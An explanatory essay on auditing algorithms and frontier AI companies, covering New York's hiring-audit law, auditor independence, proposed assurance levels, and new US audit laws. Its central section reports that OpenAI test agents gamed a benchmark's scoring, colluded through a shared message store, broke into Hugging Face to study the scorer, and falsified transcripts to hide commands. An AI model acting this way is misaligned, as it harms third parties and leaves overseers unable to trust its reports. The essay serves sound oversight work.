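An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the criteria and who sees the result. The three laws differ on these points.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or vendor | The platform | No outside auditor |
| Who pays | The employer or vendor | The platform | The provider |
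| Who sets the criteria | The city sets the calculations, with no pass mark | The Act sets the duties, and the auditor works out how to test them | The Act and technical standards |
| Who sees the result | The public sees a summary | Regulators see the full report, and the public a version that may have redactions | Regulators can ask for the file |

New York City's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the client can choose another auditor the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had used another of their own departments for the audit, reasoning that it was independent enough.

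The people they interviewed also disagreed about whether auditors should advise their clients. Some sold help with reducing bias alongside the audit. Others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict, since an auditor who helps fix a tool will later be judging their own work. American financial law bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and the Digital Services Act has a similar ban covering the year before and the year after an audit. However, one auditor said that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and so made the audit better.

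The audit criteria matter as much as the auditor's independence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes practitioners under Local Law 144 who had to derive their own criteria from the law and their experience. Even a strictly independent auditor who can choose the criteria may choose easy ones, and two honest auditors may reach different verdicts on the same tool.

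The survey *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, made six recommendations that anticipated many of these problems: mandatory independent audits against clear standards, notice to the people affected, disclosure of the main findings, reporting of real-world harm, involvement of the people most at risk, and evaluation or even accreditation of auditors. New York adopted the audits, the notices and some of the disclosure, but left out clear standards for auditors, harm reporting, a role for applicants and any check on the auditors.

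Other industries have more experience with these choices. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three co-authors compared audits in finance, environmental regulation and health care. They found that the arrangements vary widely, and concluded that audits are unlikely to hold companies to account unless the institutions around them are well designed. In American finance, for example, a public board inspects the auditors, and Groves and colleagues suggest a similar body for algorithm auditors.

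Wright and colleagues cite an experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other auditors to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less.

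The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It still gives strong reason to doubt audits in which the auditee picks the auditor and nobody checks the work. A regulator can't copy its checks directly, because checking a bias audit requires the applicants' data instead of a reading from a chimney. But a law could require auditors to keep that data so that a second auditor can repeat the calculations for a random sample of audits.

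### Are weak audits worse than none?

Critics worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a product look safe. There are examples under Local Law 144. When the law took effect, one news outlet said it made companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. These companies treated a ratio above 0.8, which measures one kind of disparity, as proof that there was no bias.

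Defenders reply that a weak law is a start. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared it to the first pancake, which comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Some auditors said the law had led clients to document their AI systems and take an interest in data governance. But these auditors sell such services, which some found more lucrative than the audits, so their claims are weak evidence on their own.

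The defenders' better argument comes from the critics' own work. Researchers could measure the missing data and expose the random test scores, and the Comptroller could catch DCWP's mistakes, only because employers had to publish something. Without the law, applicants would have even less information. The false reassurance may not have reached many applicants, since trained students had trouble finding the reports. It probably matters more for employers, who may rely on a vendor's audit when choosing a tool.

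Nobody has shown whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think its design makes it impossible to find out, because employers can leave the sample whenever they like. This weakens the case for starting small and tightening later, which depends on learning from the early results.

Some of the remedies are inexpensive. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the regulator in a standard format, with a version number for the tool, and keep old audits public. That would help with the audits employers already publish. To deal with null compliance, the city could require employers to file a list of all their hiring software, including any they consider exempt and why. Inspectors could then pick employers at random and check whether the supposedly exempt software plays as small a role in their decisions as they claim.

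## What can outside auditors conclude about a frontier AI company?

A bias audit under New York City's law covers one tool and one type of job. Auditing a frontier AI company, which builds the most capable general-purpose models, is a much larger task. Each company runs many models, keeps some from the public, and treats much of the evidence about them as confidential. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use that non-public evidence to check the company's safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

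### How a true finding can mislead

An auditor who is right about one model can still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn about this abstraction error. Configuration drift is one way to make it, and they describe three others.

One problem is portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines only the best-known or best-behaved system. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a research prototype with fewer safeguards, or a customer runs a special version in its own data centre.

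Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A chatbot may refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a user could split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Conversely, good controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

A company may protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss the larger risk, theft of the weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

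To avoid such errors, they want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Unexplained use of computing power may reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit report to state how much confidence readers should have in it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access provided at lower levels.

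| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that are hard to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; interviews across several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
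| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

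Suppose a company tells its auditors that it has no secret models. At AAL-1, the auditors would mostly have to accept a written statement from staff. At AAL-2, they could compare the statement with records of how the company used its computing power. That might expose a careless omission, but a dishonest company could leave a secret model's run out of the records. At AAL-3, the auditors would have a full account of computing use and could confirm that no run above an agreed size was missing. At AAL-4, they would also verify the hardware, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

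The tests also become more demanding at each level. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and make a limited attempt to bypass the safeguards. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for sandbagging, and ask staff in several departments whether the company follows its policies. At AAL-3, they monitor the models continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them.

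In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 achievable by mid-year. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, but guessed that these could be ready in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

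AAL-1 is a modest standard that would not count as an audit in some other industries. It supports conclusions about one system for a short time, and these don't extend to the company's other models. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for the company to deceive the auditor. This is useful, but the company may itself be mistaken. If a model had an objective that its developer didn't know about, it wouldn't appear in even completely honest records. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the best alignment techniques could still have unknown weaknesses at AAL-3. That level includes extensive interpretability research, but current tools can't reliably find hidden objectives. "Very high assurance" therefore describes an auditor's conclusions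 about the company's honesty better than anyone's conclusions about its models.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

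The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. By mistake, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

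Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags.

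The incident shows why findings about one model may not apply to a whole company. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Sol dated 26 June, less than two weeks before the agents set up the message board. Even an accurate evaluation of Sol couldn't establish what the unreleased model would do.

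Testing one agent at a time would also have missed much of the behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have alone.

### Seven questions and six days

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something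 worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI limited the period to 26 June through 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report included more than 100. They stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This helps, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

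The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved a great deal.

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | A better account, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity |
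| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents involved | A detailed history, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

An important finding was that agents had learned to falsify transcripts, either by showing one command while running another or by replacing a command's real output. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such changes. The changes the team found were all small, obvious tests, but an earlier automated search for deception had missed them. A report published after the first visit would not have included them.

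The team also checked how complete its records were. It took 100 random messages from the main board and used software to trace who wrote each one. The software matched 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to a likely author, and failed on one. That result puts the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents at about 4.7%, so the team could be fairly confident that it had the agents responsible for at least 95% of the messages. Gaps in those agents' transcripts reduced the activity covered to a little over 90%.

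### What those terms allowed

Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal model, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. This limited what they could conclude about causes. From the record of what the model had done, they could see that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, but they couldn't give the same agents solvable tasks and compare. By contrast, when the UK AI Security Institute studied Mythos 5's attack on a software project, it replayed the incident with different information and measured the effect.

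The investigators also had far too much material to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the team took some time to catch, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that this method would fail completely if the models were scheming together. That seems right. The team defends the method by arguing that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

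| Conclusion | Support from the investigation |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Good. The records were nearly complete, though an AI model did the counting |
| Agents understood that the attack was outside their task | Good for the agents quoted, but this check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Weak. An AI search found few cases and could have missed others |
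| Impossible tasks led agents to cheat | Fair. The agents' reasoning fits this, but there was no experiment |
| OpenAI's safeguards would now prevent a similar attack | None. This was out of scope |

OpenAI's report, published the same day, covers some of what the investigators had to leave out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it reveals that the company didn't know about the breach for a week and that its monitoring was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. These admissions are fairly believable because they embarrass the company, but they may not be complete. The METR and Redwood team didn't see the report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers,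 including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Because CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, this is closer to a second-party audit.

METR says a fuller investigation would involve trying to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the planned fixes addressed the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

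The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into any assurance level. It was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, and the team could not use the main model, yet it relied on test logs and information about a past incident, which Brundage and colleagues include only at AAL-2 and above. An auditor in this position would do better to grade each conclusion separately than to assign one level to the whole report.

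### Do companies act on the findings?

An outside evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper et al., 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks for public evidence that companies act on such evaluations. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, with 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard by the companies' own published standards.

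Of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company documented a step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

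The 86% figure includes any warnings that companies acted on without saying so publicly. If an evaluator found a way round a chatbot's safeguards and the company quietly fixed it in the next version, the study would record no response. Companies may have security reasons for not describing a fix, or may have found the problem themselves first. The share of warnings they ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so the study is good evidence that the public usually can't check whether an evaluation made any difference.

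There are exceptions. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI changed its practice.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would make a company's responses to audit findings easier to check. The company and a supervisory body would both receive the auditor's full report, including confidential material. The company would then have to document what it did about each problem and why, and the auditor would retest the system, checking also for related faults that the fix had introduced. The public might still see only part of this, but at least one body outside the company would know whether it had acted on a serious finding.

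### New laws and a voluntary accord

Three American states passed measures on AI auditors in 2026. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition summarises them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group suggested wording for the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California measures, so it isn't a neutral observer.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access to the results, keeping them and publishing them |
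| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation |

Only the Illinois law requires frontier companies to undergo audits. It also requires them to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year, so auditors can check each company against its plan. California has started with a register of auditors, which could keep out incompetent firms. If audits are defined broadly, the register could also cover academics and journalists, who have done some of the most useful work on algorithms without a company's permission. Virginia legislators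 may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

These measures matter partly because existing reporting rules can miss serious incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. That law covers "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, but they did so during an evaluation.

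Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary promises to the White House in an accord they signed in September 2026. The accord set no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Staff assigned to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
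| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor may also start a month before the company's minimum standards are ready in January, and would then need other criteria at first. Because the company sets the minimum standards itself, an auditor who confirms that it meets them shows that it kept its promises, but weak standards would be easy to meet.

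### Embedded or independent?

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators work inside the company with a lot of access, similar to an employee's. At the other end, many independent auditors have little access.

The Hugging Face investigation is a strong argument for embedding auditors in AI companies. An outsider with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have learned that an unreleased model was coordinating an attack, or found falsified commands in its transcripts. But access alone isn't enough, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had every relevant message from the main board by the end of their first visit, but they had too little time to study the messages to draw confident conclusions.

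Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's permission to publish. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw from publication. Such a clause may encourage companies to take part, but it can also keep bad findings from the public, who may learn only that a review took place. Disagreements between companies and evaluators about what belongs in a public summary can also delay its release.

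For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell exactly where the evidence was incomplete.

Independent auditors with little access can choose their own questions, test public products without asking, and publish whatever they find. In 2025, METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. This approach works best for public models, because these auditors can't test a prototype that only the company's staff can use.

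Embedded evaluators are hard to replace for questions about internal models, safeguards and decisions, and the most important term in their contract is probably the right to publish unfavourable findings. Outsiders can test claims about a public product, and their results can be good evidence that is harder for the company to suppress. They can also check some of the embedded evaluators' work. For example, if an embedded team reports that a public model refuses certain requests, anyone with an account can try those requests.

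### Who pays the auditor?

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the evaluation field's independence as well as its science. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would forbid payments that depend on the result, but they recognise that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a harsh report to lose them the next contract. They compare the risk to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

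Auditors in other fields often limit how much of their income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. That is difficult with so few frontier AI companies. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord, with no other income, would get about 17% from each. It could lower that share by auditing smaller AI companies or doing other work, but consulting for the companies it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

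Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or large business customers could pay instead. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they might care less about harms their policies don't cover, or about a disaster too large for them to pay for. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. Under the accord, companies are instead to hire their own auditors by then, and presumably pay them.

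An auditor that takes no fee can still feel pressure from the company it audits. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models in their analysis. Wijk and colleagues state that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They also worried that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report includes much that is unflattering to OpenAI. But an auditor paid by an insurer or a public fund would face the same pressure if the company could still refuse to let it back in.
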